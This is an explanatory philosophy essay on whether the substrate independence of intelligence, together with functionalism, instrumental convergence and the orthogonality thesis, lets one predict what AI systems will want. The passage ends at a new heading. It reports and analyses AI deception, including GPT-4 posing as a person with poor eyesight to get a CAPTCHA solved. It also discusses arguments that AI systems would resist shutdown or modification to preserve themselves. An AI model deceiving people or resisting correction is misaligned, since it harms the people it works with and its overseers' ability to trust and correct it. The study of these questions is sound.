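# Does the substrate independence of intelligence support predictions about what AI systems will want?

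## What substrate independence says, and the step from it to motives

Substrate independence is the claim that a capacity depends on a system's organization and can exist in different materials, or substrates. For example, people do arithmetic with neurons, pocket calculators do it with silicon, and older adding machines did it with metal gears. For intelligence, the claim implies that a machine could reason as well as a person without containing living tissue. Common arguments that human-level artificial intelligence is possible rest on some version of this claim.

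Substrate independence alone is not enough to predict what AI systems will want. Some people expect self-preservation and deception to come with intelligence in silicon, because humans, the most intelligent beings we know of, protect themselves and lie. Others expect a silicon system to want nothing, because it is made of different material. Functionalism, the theory of mind behind substrate independence, helps show what else both predictions need.

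### Functionalism and Putnam's argument

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states, in the way that water is H2O. On this identity theory, pain is a kind of neural event that neuroscience will one day specify. Hilary Putnam set out the best-known objection in *The nature of mental states* (1975), which first appeared in 1967. An identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state shared by every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and molluscs (Putnam had no doubt that octopuses feel pain). Any extraterrestrial in pain would have to share it too, and the brain of a creature that cannot feel pain must be unable to enter it. Yet even on Earth, the brains of animals that feel pain differ a good deal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, reptiles lack the cortex that mammals have.

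Putnam allowed that such a state was possible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have nearly the same structure, so evolution might conceivably produce the same physical correlate of pain wherever pain evolves. But identity theorists claim that every mental state has its own single physical correlate. One counterexample would refute the theory, such as hunger having one physical basis in a mammal and another in an octopus, and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that someone could find one.

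The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a reply by David Lewis. It sounds contradictory to say that the only winning lottery number is 03 and that it is 61, but both can be true if 03 won this week and 61 won last week. In the same way, pain can be one brain state in humans and a different one in molluscs. This reply lets the theorist keep identifying pain with brain states, but it requires a separate account for each kind of nervous system and leaves no single physical kind to which all pains belong.

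Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which means that a state counts as pain because of its causal role, that is, its causes and effects. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes a wish for relief, a belief that one is in pain, and behaviour such as nursing the injured spot. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* presents the general idea roughly as the view that being in a given mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways and to enter certain other mental states, depending on sensory input and one's other mental states.

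Putnam made this precise by borrowing the machine table from the theory of computing. A machine table is a set of instructions that specifies what a system does and which state it enters next, given its current state and input. Here is a toy table for a creature that reacts to injury.

| Current state | Input: no damage | Input: damage |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Carry on; stay in S1 | Pull away; go to S2 |
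| S2 | Shield the spot; go to S1 | Cry out; stay in S2 |

The table describes S1 and S2 only by how they relate to inputs, behaviour and each other. It doesn't specify what the creature is made of. S2 is whatever state damage leads to from S1 and makes the creature shield the spot once the damage stops. The same input produces different behaviour in S1 and S2, so an observer who knows only the stimulus cannot predict the response.

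A physical system realizes a table when its own states follow the table's pattern. Putnam's tables contained probabilities, while the toy table has fixed outcomes. Suppose the step from S1 to S2 has a probability of 0.73. In the example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, brain state B5 leads to brain state B67 with that same probability after the matching stimulus. B5 then realizes S1 in that brain. In a robot, a pattern of voltages could realize S1.

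Putnam held that a creature needs much more than two states to feel pain. Its organization had to include something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage to the body. The damage signals had to rank very low on the preference function. So Putnam's specification of a creature that can feel pain includes something close to wanting, which does not follow from the creature's being a machine, whatever it is made of.

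Putnam also pointed out that people ascribe such states on the basis of behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour aimed at drinking and changed once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour in two systems is a reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. To find out whether a machine has a motive, a functionalist therefore has to examine what it does and how it works inside, since knowing that a silicon system can have motives does not show whether this one does.

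Multiple realizability is the thesis that several different physical kinds can realize one mental kind, just as a spring trap and a glue board are both mousetraps because of what they do to mice. The example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees, and which implanted chips might one day support. The chips are only a possible case, and the actual cases, such as the bees, are disputed. In a well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see, which suggested that auditory tissue could support vision. Sceptics answered that the animals saw much worse than normal ferrets and that their auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. By 1988 Putnam had changed his view and was arguing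 that two systems can share a mental state without being in the same computational state, which makes multiple realizability an objection to the machine-table version of functionalism.

### Three strengths of the claim

This line of thought, applied to intelligence instead of pain, becomes the claim that intelligence is substrate independent. The claim has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

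At its weakest, substrate independence is the claim that some material other than neurons could support intelligence. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for this by way of brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's inner processes close enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Since an emulation would be a human-level AI, he concluded that such AI will exist unless disaster or unwillingness prevents it. Searle and Block had objected that a system might duplicate a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers set the objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside it.

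A stronger claim is that any material will do as long as it can take on the right organization. Max Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, compared computation to sound. A sound wave in a gas needs the gas, but any gas will do, and physicists worked out the wave equation before anyone had shown that molecules exist. Computation also needs matter, but any matter will do if people can arrange it into logic gates, connected neurons or some other building block of a universal computer, which can run any program that other computers can run. On this version of the claim, copying the organization is enough to copy the intelligence.

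The strongest claim is that material makes no difference to anything mental. Tegmark's essay ends with a slogan to that effect, "Matter doesn't matter", and extends it to consciousness. The rest of the essay supports a weaker claim, that *most* details of the substrate are irrelevant. Even in the sound example, one number, the wave speed, depends on the gas. Silicon and neurons may also differ in speed. In a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Sam Harris said electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. Within the same few minutes, Harris relied both on substrate independence and on the substrate having a large effect.

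The versions of substrate independence differ in what they imply about motives. The possibility claim implies nothing about them. The claim that organization suffices implies that a machine with the functional organization of a human mind would have human motives, provided that motives are also functional states. An emulated brain, for example, would presumably want what its original wanted. This prediction depends entirely on the copied organization, so it does not apply to machines organized differently, and engineers do not build today's AI systems by copying brains neuron by neuron. The strongest claim would remove the material as a reason to expect *different* motives, which is some help in answering the sceptics, but it does not identify any motive that a machine would have.

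### The inference and its missing premise

Written out, the step from substrate independence to motives looks like this:

1. Intelligence can exist in silicon.
2. AI systems are intelligent, or will be.
3. The intelligent beings we know protect themselves and deceive.
4. So AI systems will protect themselves and deceive.

Premise 1 is the possibility claim, and premise 2 describes or forecasts a technology. Together they imply that AI systems are or will be intelligent, but they show at most that such systems could have a particular motive. Both premises are compatible with an AI system that fights to stay switched on and with one that is indifferent to being switched off.

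The argument therefore depends on premise 3, which generalizes from a sample. Philosophers call a generalization projectible when the observed cases give some reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. The intelligent beings we know also breathe oxygen and consist mostly of water. If we replace the motives in premise 3 with "breathe oxygen", the argument keeps its form but its conclusion becomes silly. Anyone who accepts the original and rejects the parody needs a reason why self-protection goes with intelligence and breathing does not, and the list contains no such reason. Premise 1 makes the difficulty worse, because it implies that intelligence can exist without living tissue, which every known intelligent being has. Defenders of the argument then need to explain why intelligence could not also exist without the motives.

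The sample is also narrow. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but someone who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Including clever animals widens the cluster somewhat, but evolution produced all of these minds.

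The argument needs the further premise that AI systems will share whatever makes the known intelligent beings protect themselves and deceive others.

### Who argues what

The writers best known for predicting self-preservation in AI do not reason from substrate independence. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted "drives" in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He derived these drives from the systems' pursuit of goals, although "of any design" can sound like a remark about materials. In a talk on the paper, which Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) reproduces, Omohundro said that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to one particular architecture, some characteristics of which resemble human drives. On this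 account, the drives come from an architecture that the systems come to share.

Bostrom is more explicit, and begins by warning against the expectation that the numbered argument encourages. People attribute motives to machines where there is "really no ground for expecting human-like drives and passions". He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes old science-fiction magazines that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect with its own evolutionary history would find women attractive because the artist did. An AI could be stranger than such a monster, because an evolved alien would plausibly care about food, injury or its offspring, while an artificial mind need not have any of these as a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island.

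Bostrom nevertheless thinks prediction is possible and gives three ways to do it. We can know what goal competent designers built in, know that the system copies a human template, as an emulation would, or work out which intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals. None of the three depends on what the system is made of. Bostrom also has reservations about Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Filing a tax return, for example, serves many people's goals, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

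Popular texts put the two claims side by side. Harris argues that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI will arrive must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, or that humans are far below the highest possible level of intelligence. All three concern whether such machines will exist. Harris argues for the danger separately, saying that the machines would be so competent that even a slight divergence between their goals and human ones could be ruinous. He denies that they will become malevolent on their own, and compares them to builders who destroy anthills without hating ants. But he does not explain in the talk where the machines' goals would come from or why they would diverge from human goals, so a listener who already accepts the claim about information processing may not notice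 that the claim about goals is unsupported.

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, has the same structure. It argues in one passage that superhuman AI is physically possible, because a brain is quarks and electrons arranged in a way that computes. It argues in a later passage that machines can have goals "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", as a heat-seeking missile does. It does not infer either claim from the other.

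Tegmark, the institute's president, comes closer to connecting substrate independence with motives. Tegmark concludes from it that people should reject "carbon-chauvinism" and the view that intelligent machines will always be "our unconscious slaves". This is mainly a point about consciousness. It may make readers less confident that machines will obey, but it does not show what disobedient machines would want. Tegmark's argument about self-preservation is quite different. In *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from the book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark raises the objection that people design AIs, whereas evolution shaped the creatures that hoard and fight, so an AI could just as well be unambitious and self-sacrificing. Tegmark answers with the example of a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot can save no more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason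 to stay intact, whatever it is made of.

### Four candidates for the connecting premise

One way to fill the gap is to claim that AI systems literally have goals. The Future of Life Institute considers this obvious in the narrow sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, denies it. The post argues that people define the space of moves a chess program searches and how it searches them, so the goal of winning belongs to the people. But even if AI systems do have goals, that would not be enough to fill the gap, because the heat-seeking missile has a goal in the narrow sense and destroys itself in reaching it.

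Another possible premise is that the traits of intelligent beings carry over from one material to another, so what is true of intelligence in neurons will also be true of it in silicon. This premise would make the generalization in premise 3 projectible, and it is the natural one for a functionalist. But philosophers of mind disagree about it, and Jaegwon Kim argued that when a kind has very different realizers, there may be no laws that hold across all of them.

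A third candidate, which underlies the sheep-saving robot example, is that self-preservation helps achieve almost any goal. Bostrom calls the general form of this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Intelligence matters here because a better reasoner is more likely to notice which means would help. Substrate independence adds only that a machine could reason well enough to notice them.

The remaining candidate is that training gives AI systems human motives. Bostrom's argument from a human template was meant for brain emulations, but language models resemble people because of their training. In pretraining, they learn to predict text, much of it written by people who were looking after themselves and sometimes lying. Post-training then shapes them into assistants or agents. If they do acquire human motives this way, those motives come from the data, and an equally intelligent system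 that learned from something else might not have them.

### The opposite inference

One can also argue the opposite, that AI systems will lack human motives because those motives come from living tissue, which AI systems don't have. This argument also needs a further premise, that wanting something requires a property that living material has and silicon lacks. The possibility of intelligence in silicon does not refute that premise, because a person can consistently believe that silicon can support intelligence but not motivation.

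*It's not Intelligence*, a reply to Harris on the blog Conscious Entities, distinguishes computation, inventiveness and agency, and argues that they are detachable. Computers have plenty of computation, but a takeover would require desires, plans and intentions, and the post says there has been no progress towards those. In the comments, its author explains that real intentions require thoughts *about* the future, and that computational processes are not about anything, so they can only imitate agency. If that is right, it would apply just as well to a computation run on living neurons, so the argument has little to do with silicon. The Utrecht post's point about chess programs also doesn't depend on the material, since it concerns who wrote the algorithm.

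A commenter on the blog answered that a machine that only imitates intentions can still be dangerous if it behaves as if it had them. The same reply limits what doubts about machine consciousness can show. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, Magnus Vinding interviewed Pearce, a philosopher who rejects the step from the substrate-neutrality of computation to conscious machines. Even if Pearce is right, a computer without feelings could still act to prevent its own shutdown. A sceptic who predicts that it won't because it is made of silicon has to show that silicon changes what the system does.

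## What functionalism says about having goals, and what it leaves open

Anyone who predicts what an AI system will want assumes that it can want things. Functionalists can defend this assumption, because they hold that a desire is a state with a certain causal role, and a machine could have a state with that role. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that have learned to mislead people, gives the clearest published version of this defence. It appears in an appendix because the paper's definition of deception does not require AI systems to literally have goals.

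### Deception without literal goals

Lying usually means saying something you believe is false and intending someone else to believe it. To apply that definition to a machine, one would first have to establish that the machine has beliefs and intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as regularly causing people to believe false things as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs only need to follow a pattern that makes sense as the result of optimizing for something else, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. Their practical test is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

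The definition excludes accidents, such as a chatbot occasionally inventing a book title, but it still covers very different cases. When OpenAI's model GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it persuaded a person to solve the puzzle by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight. This looks like a lie with a purpose. Language models also repeat the misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, but this requires no purpose beyond predicting text, because people write such things and the models learned to imitate them.

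The difference may not matter much to someone worried about fraud or misinformation, since a false belief can do harm either way, but it matters for predicting motives. A system that aims to mislead someone will try another story if the first one fails, while a system that has merely picked up a misconception won't. So evidence that AI systems deceive in this broad sense is not yet evidence that they want to deceive anyone.

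### The argument from functionalism

In the appendix, Park and colleagues argue that today's AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They start from functionalism, which they call the dominant view in philosophy and cognitive science. If functionalism is true, an AI system needs what they call "appropriately complex functional capabilities" to have a goal, but it doesn't need human neural structure or brain tissue, and it probably doesn't need conscious experience.

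They give two reasons to accept functionalism. One is that if beliefs and desires are complex patterns of behaviour, scientists can study them by ordinary methods. The other is multiple realizability, which they support, as Putnam did, by pointing to the variety of brains that can feel pain. They add a thought experiment from Chalmers in which someone gradually replaces each of your neurons with an electric circuit that plays the same role. You would apparently keep your beliefs and goals throughout.

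Like brain emulation, the thought experiment involves copying the organization of a human brain, so we can learn little from it about language models. We need some other reason to think that they have goals.

For Park and colleagues, that reason is that goals help to explain behaviour. We attribute beliefs and desires to people because we could hardly make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and some philosophers since W. V. Quine have held that the best test of whether something exists is whether our best theories need it. Language models sometimes answer questions honestly and sometimes don't, and attributing goals to them helps to predict which they will do. If a model answers honestly, a goal of being honest explains the answer. When GPT-4 misled the person, it had the goal of getting the CAPTCHA solved.

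It is easy to explain a model's answer by a goal if we choose the goal after seeing the answer. If we attribute a goal of honesty whenever the model answers honestly and a goal of trickery whenever it answers dishonestly, we learn nothing beyond what the model said. Goals start to explain something when we attribute them in advance and they correctly predict what the model does in new situations. The appendix similarly says that any framework for studying language models should produce hypotheses that evidence could refute. It also says that the warnings about deception would stand even if models only play roles or predict words without understanding them.

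Multiple realizability therefore has a limited role in the argument. It answers the objection that it makes no sense to speak of goals in a machine. The evidence that particular systems deceive comes from the survey of what those systems did.

### Does a booking agent want to book a flight?

Functionalists disagree about which causal role makes a state a desire, and whether a machine has desires can depend on the answer. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a web browser, a file of notes and a payment card. It searches, writes the best fare in its notes, finds that one airline's page is broken, tries another site and pays. Did the agent want to book the flight?

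On a dispositional account, whether an agent wants to book a flight depends on how it would act in a range of circumstances. Robert Stalnaker's version defines desire and belief together. To want something is to be disposed to do what would probably bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to do what would probably satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. A single action therefore does not reveal a desire, since opening a travel site suggests a desire for a flight only in someone who thinks the site sells flights. We also have to ask whether the agent would change sites if a cheaper fare appeared elsewhere, and whether it would stop if it learned that a colleague had already bought the ticket. If it would mostly respond in these ways, on this account it wants to book the flight, whatever is going on inside it.

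Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) draw this conclusion about a real system in *AI Wellbeing*. In a 2023 experiment, researchers ran language-model agents in a simulated world called Smallville. Each agent began with a written backstory, stored its observations as sentences and used the language model to plan its day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and adjusted its plans to suit. It is hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

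The dispositional account attributes goals to a wide range of systems. One objection to similar views is that they would attribute beliefs and desires even to thermometers. Daniel Dennett, who held one of those views, replied that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

On a representational account such as Jerry Fodor's, having a desire takes more than behaving in a certain way. The system must have an internal state that represents what it wants, and that state must meet three conditions. We must be able to evaluate it against the world, as we do when we check whether a belief is true or a wish has come true. It must have causal powers. And the generalizations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of it, such as that people who want something tend to do what they think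 will get it.

The booking agent's notes seem to meet all three. What happens in the world determines whether the instruction to book a flight to Lisbon has been carried out. The instruction also affects what the agent does, because the program feeds the notes back to the language model at every step. If someone changed "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the file, the agent would presumably start looking for flights to Porto. The agent also combines the instruction with what it has learned about fares, much as a human travel agent would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the same case for the Smallville agents and remark that these agents' language of thought is English.

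An agent without a notes file is harder to judge, because any representation would have to be in its activations, the temporary numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reviews evidence that activations can represent things. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They trained a second program, called a probe, to identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and its error rate was only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change how a square was represented, the model's predicted moves changed. So the model had an internal state that represented the board and affected its output. But this state represents how things are, so it is more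 like a belief than a desire. To find a desire in the booking agent by the same method, researchers would need to find a state that represents the flight as something to bring about, and show that editing it makes the agent pursue something else.

Psychofunctionalists take the role of a mental state from the empirical psychology of humans, which makes their standard much harder to meet. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes one such account of belief, in which people form beliefs automatically, feel a motivating discomfort when evidence goes against a belief, and hold a belief more strongly over time if nothing disturbs it. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to fit this account. A similar account of desire would presumably include facts such as how hunger returns after a meal and distracts people from their work. The booking agent's "desire" for a ticket does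 neither, so a psychofunctionalist would probably deny that it is a desire. Critics call this approach chauvinistic, because it could also deny desires to an intelligent alien whose psychology differed from ours.

Some philosophers hold a hedonic theory of desire, on which wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. On this theory, a machine without conscious experience could not want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that we can imagine someone who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it.

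Even if the agent has no desires, it may still keep trying when a page fails to load, and it may still resist shutdown. The same is true if it isn't conscious.

### Recent arguments about language models

Philosophers who have applied these accounts to current systems disagree about which mental states those systems have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Cappelen and Dever argued more directly in 2025 that language models have both. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Cappelen and Dever appeal to the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, although Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Deception* and *AI Wellbeing*. They think that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires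 require.

Their best evidence for desires comes from coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test code in many files, and change their plans when something fails. But they also list features of current agents that weaken the case. The user supplies the goal, and each session starts with nothing carried over from earlier ones. The agent's behaviour also reflects its pretraining, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. They cite Millière, who argued in 2025 that current alignment methods give models only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt.

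The weakest of these points seems to be that the user supplies the goal, since an employee who books a flight for their manager also gets the goal from someone else. But the employee has further reasons to do as the manager asks, such as keeping the job, and those reasons would remain if the manager asked for something else. It is less clear that the booking agent has anything similar. The point about memory also doesn't hold for every system, since Shevlin notes that some keep memories for a particular user.

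Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win a chess game while another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things in different conversations because it does not always say what it believes. Which reply is right would affect what we should expect about self-preservation. If each agent lasts for one conversation, its goals may not reach far into the future, while a stable goal could guide the model's behaviour in every conversation.

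Shevlin explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing "deep" mental concepts from "shallow" ones. Nausea is deep because the concept refers to particular bodily processes. Desire is relatively shallow because we usually attribute it based on lasting patterns of behaviour. If a colleague keeps buying lottery tickets, for example, we don't need to examine their brain to say they want to win. Shevlin suggests that language models may have states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree, and that asking for a simple yes or no may be a mistake.

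Shevlin also warns against taking models at their word. A system trained on human writing will talk about its wishes whether or not it has any. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude model running a vending machine business announced that it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". By the same reasoning, a model's statement that it doesn't want people to shut it down is weak evidence of such a wish unless its other behaviour fits.

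*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to connect functionalism with self-preservation. It opens with a thought experiment in which you wake up as a highly intelligent being and your designers tell you to adopt their values or be destroyed. Sekatskaya writes that, "given my human psychology", the reaction would be anger, fear and above all mistrust, and asks whether we should expect artificial agents to react differently. Functionalism alone doesn't answer that question. Sekatskaya later accepts that some key aspects of human thinking, including which goals people pursue, most likely depend on human neurophysiology. If that is right, an AI system could reason as well as a person and still not mind the threat.

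Sekatskaya's main argument for expecting AI systems to value self-preservation is that training can produce a goal-directed process inside a model, and that such a process would have a reason to avoid modification if its goals extended into the future. The paper also cites experiments on current models. It uses functionalism to define the value itself. Under this definition, a system values self-preservation if its internal states carry out courses of action that require its current functional organization to continue. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it includes a program halfway through a long calculation, which needs the computer to stay on but may do nothing to keep it on. On Stalnaker's account, a system that wanted to survive would also be disposed to act in ways that helped it survive.

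### From having desires to having particular desires

Defining desire by its role explains what it is to want something but leaves open what a particular system will want. Suppose the user tells the booking agent to delete itself once it has paid for the ticket, and the agent is disposed to do so. On Stalnaker's account, it then wants to delete itself in the same sense that it wants to book the flight. Similarly, Putnam's requirement that a creature in pain have a preference function did not settle what the creature preferred.

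Making the functional role of desire more demanding would not close the gap. Common-sense psychology arguably includes the generalization that people want to go on living, so perhaps a system meets Fodor's third condition only if it wants that too. But then we would have to find out whether the system wants to survive before we could say that it has desires, so we could not use the fact that it has desires to predict that it wants to survive. A psychofunctionalist who builds human drives into the definition of desire faces the same problem.

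Functional accounts put some limits on what a system can want. We can sensibly attribute desires to a system only if its behaviour is reasonably coherent. If an agent keeps booking a flight and cancelling it for no apparent reason, we have little basis for saying it wants the flight. This requirement limits how desires fit together, but many coherent sets of desires don't include survival.

### The orthogonality thesis

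According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so high intelligence would not guarantee that a being values its own life or cares about others. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, an agent can be highly intelligent without being any good at choosing ends.

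A few combinations of intelligence and goals may be impossible. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check each time.

The thesis draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Learning that a stove is hot makes you pull your hand away only because you don't want to be burned. If Hume was right, a machine could learn any number of facts, including facts about what is good, without gaining a new final goal. That would answer the objection that great intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, which would in turn produce certain motives.

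Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or engineers might build a powerful system in which nothing worked like a belief or a desire, and still make it pursue any goal they chose. Such a system could be dangerous even though it would fail Fodor's test.

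Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan extremely well and so count as intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

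Armstrong defends a version of the thesis by arguing that anyone who denied it would have to believe three things: that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue, that a human society that badly wanted to build such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and that no kind of training could produce one. He considers these claims extraordinarily strong. He also points to the variety among brilliant scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Because they are all human, they would be a poor sample for predicting what AI systems will want, but they show that intelligence can go with different goals.

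Orthogonality is obvious for some designs. If engineers build an AI to maximize a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, they can replace the formula without changing the rest of the system. Neural networks usually have no such separate part. Armstrong therefore argues that engineers who can build human-level AI could probably give it the goals of almost any human who has ever lived, and could then modify those goals to go beyond the ones humans have had.

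The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy, and Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. For Armstrong, the practical lesson is that designers cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then using it as though it made hostile AI likely. The thesis allows for an intelligent AI that wants above all to survive and for one that doesn't care about surviving. It also concerns only final goals, so an AI with no final goal of surviving might still protect itself as a means to something else.

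### Müller and Cannon's objection

The orthogonality thesis is also a premise in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

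They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. Premise 2 concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion does not follow.

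If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon think premise 2 needs substantial new arguments. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are bad and change them, so a being that outperformed us in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, premise 1 becomes doubtful. A chess program plays better than any human but has no information about anything outside the game, and to become dangerous it would have to take the wider world into account. Müller and Cannon see this ability to move between narrower and wider views of a problem as a mark of general intelligence.

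Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. Their objection applies to predictions of self-preservation because the reasoning that would lead a machine to protect itself might also lead it to question the goal it needs to survive to achieve.

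Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard to compare them, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, so the AI keeps its goal.

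There are exceptions when changing a goal serves it better than keeping it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI can read the paperclip maximizer's code and threatens to destroy the maximizer, along with any paperclips the more powerful AI comes across, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because this leads to more paperclips. Because of cases like this, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. Their counterexamples refute the strong version, on which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the weak version, on which each such pair is compatible in some environment.

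Häggström distinguishes between the Go program considering a thought and concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing everyone doesn't reduce the number of wins, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to accept it. Greater intelligence likewise makes one less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

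This reply works only if the program can measure value solely by its own goal. Häggström admits that the reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He also concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects the idea that a superintelligence must have good goals and argues that people who infer it from moral realism misunderstand what a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation would imply.

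This debate may not fit current language models. Häggström's paperclip maximizer judges everything by one fixed goal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model whose behaviour comes from several competing influences, and such a model may have no such goal. Reflection might then change its priorities more easily than Häggström expects. Müller and Cannon's objection suggests that reflection would lead it to moral goals, but even if its priorities did change more easily, that would not show that they would become moral or human.

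Häggström reports that Armstrong suggested a position between the two sides. It treats an AI's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects on them. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere in that space, and if the three moral claims are right, they could settle in only one place. The position between these is that there might be a limited number of places where they could settle. In that case, knowing that a system was highly intelligent would help us narrow down what it would end up wanting, but we would still need to know what goals it started with.

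## Kim's argument that kinds with different realizers may share no laws

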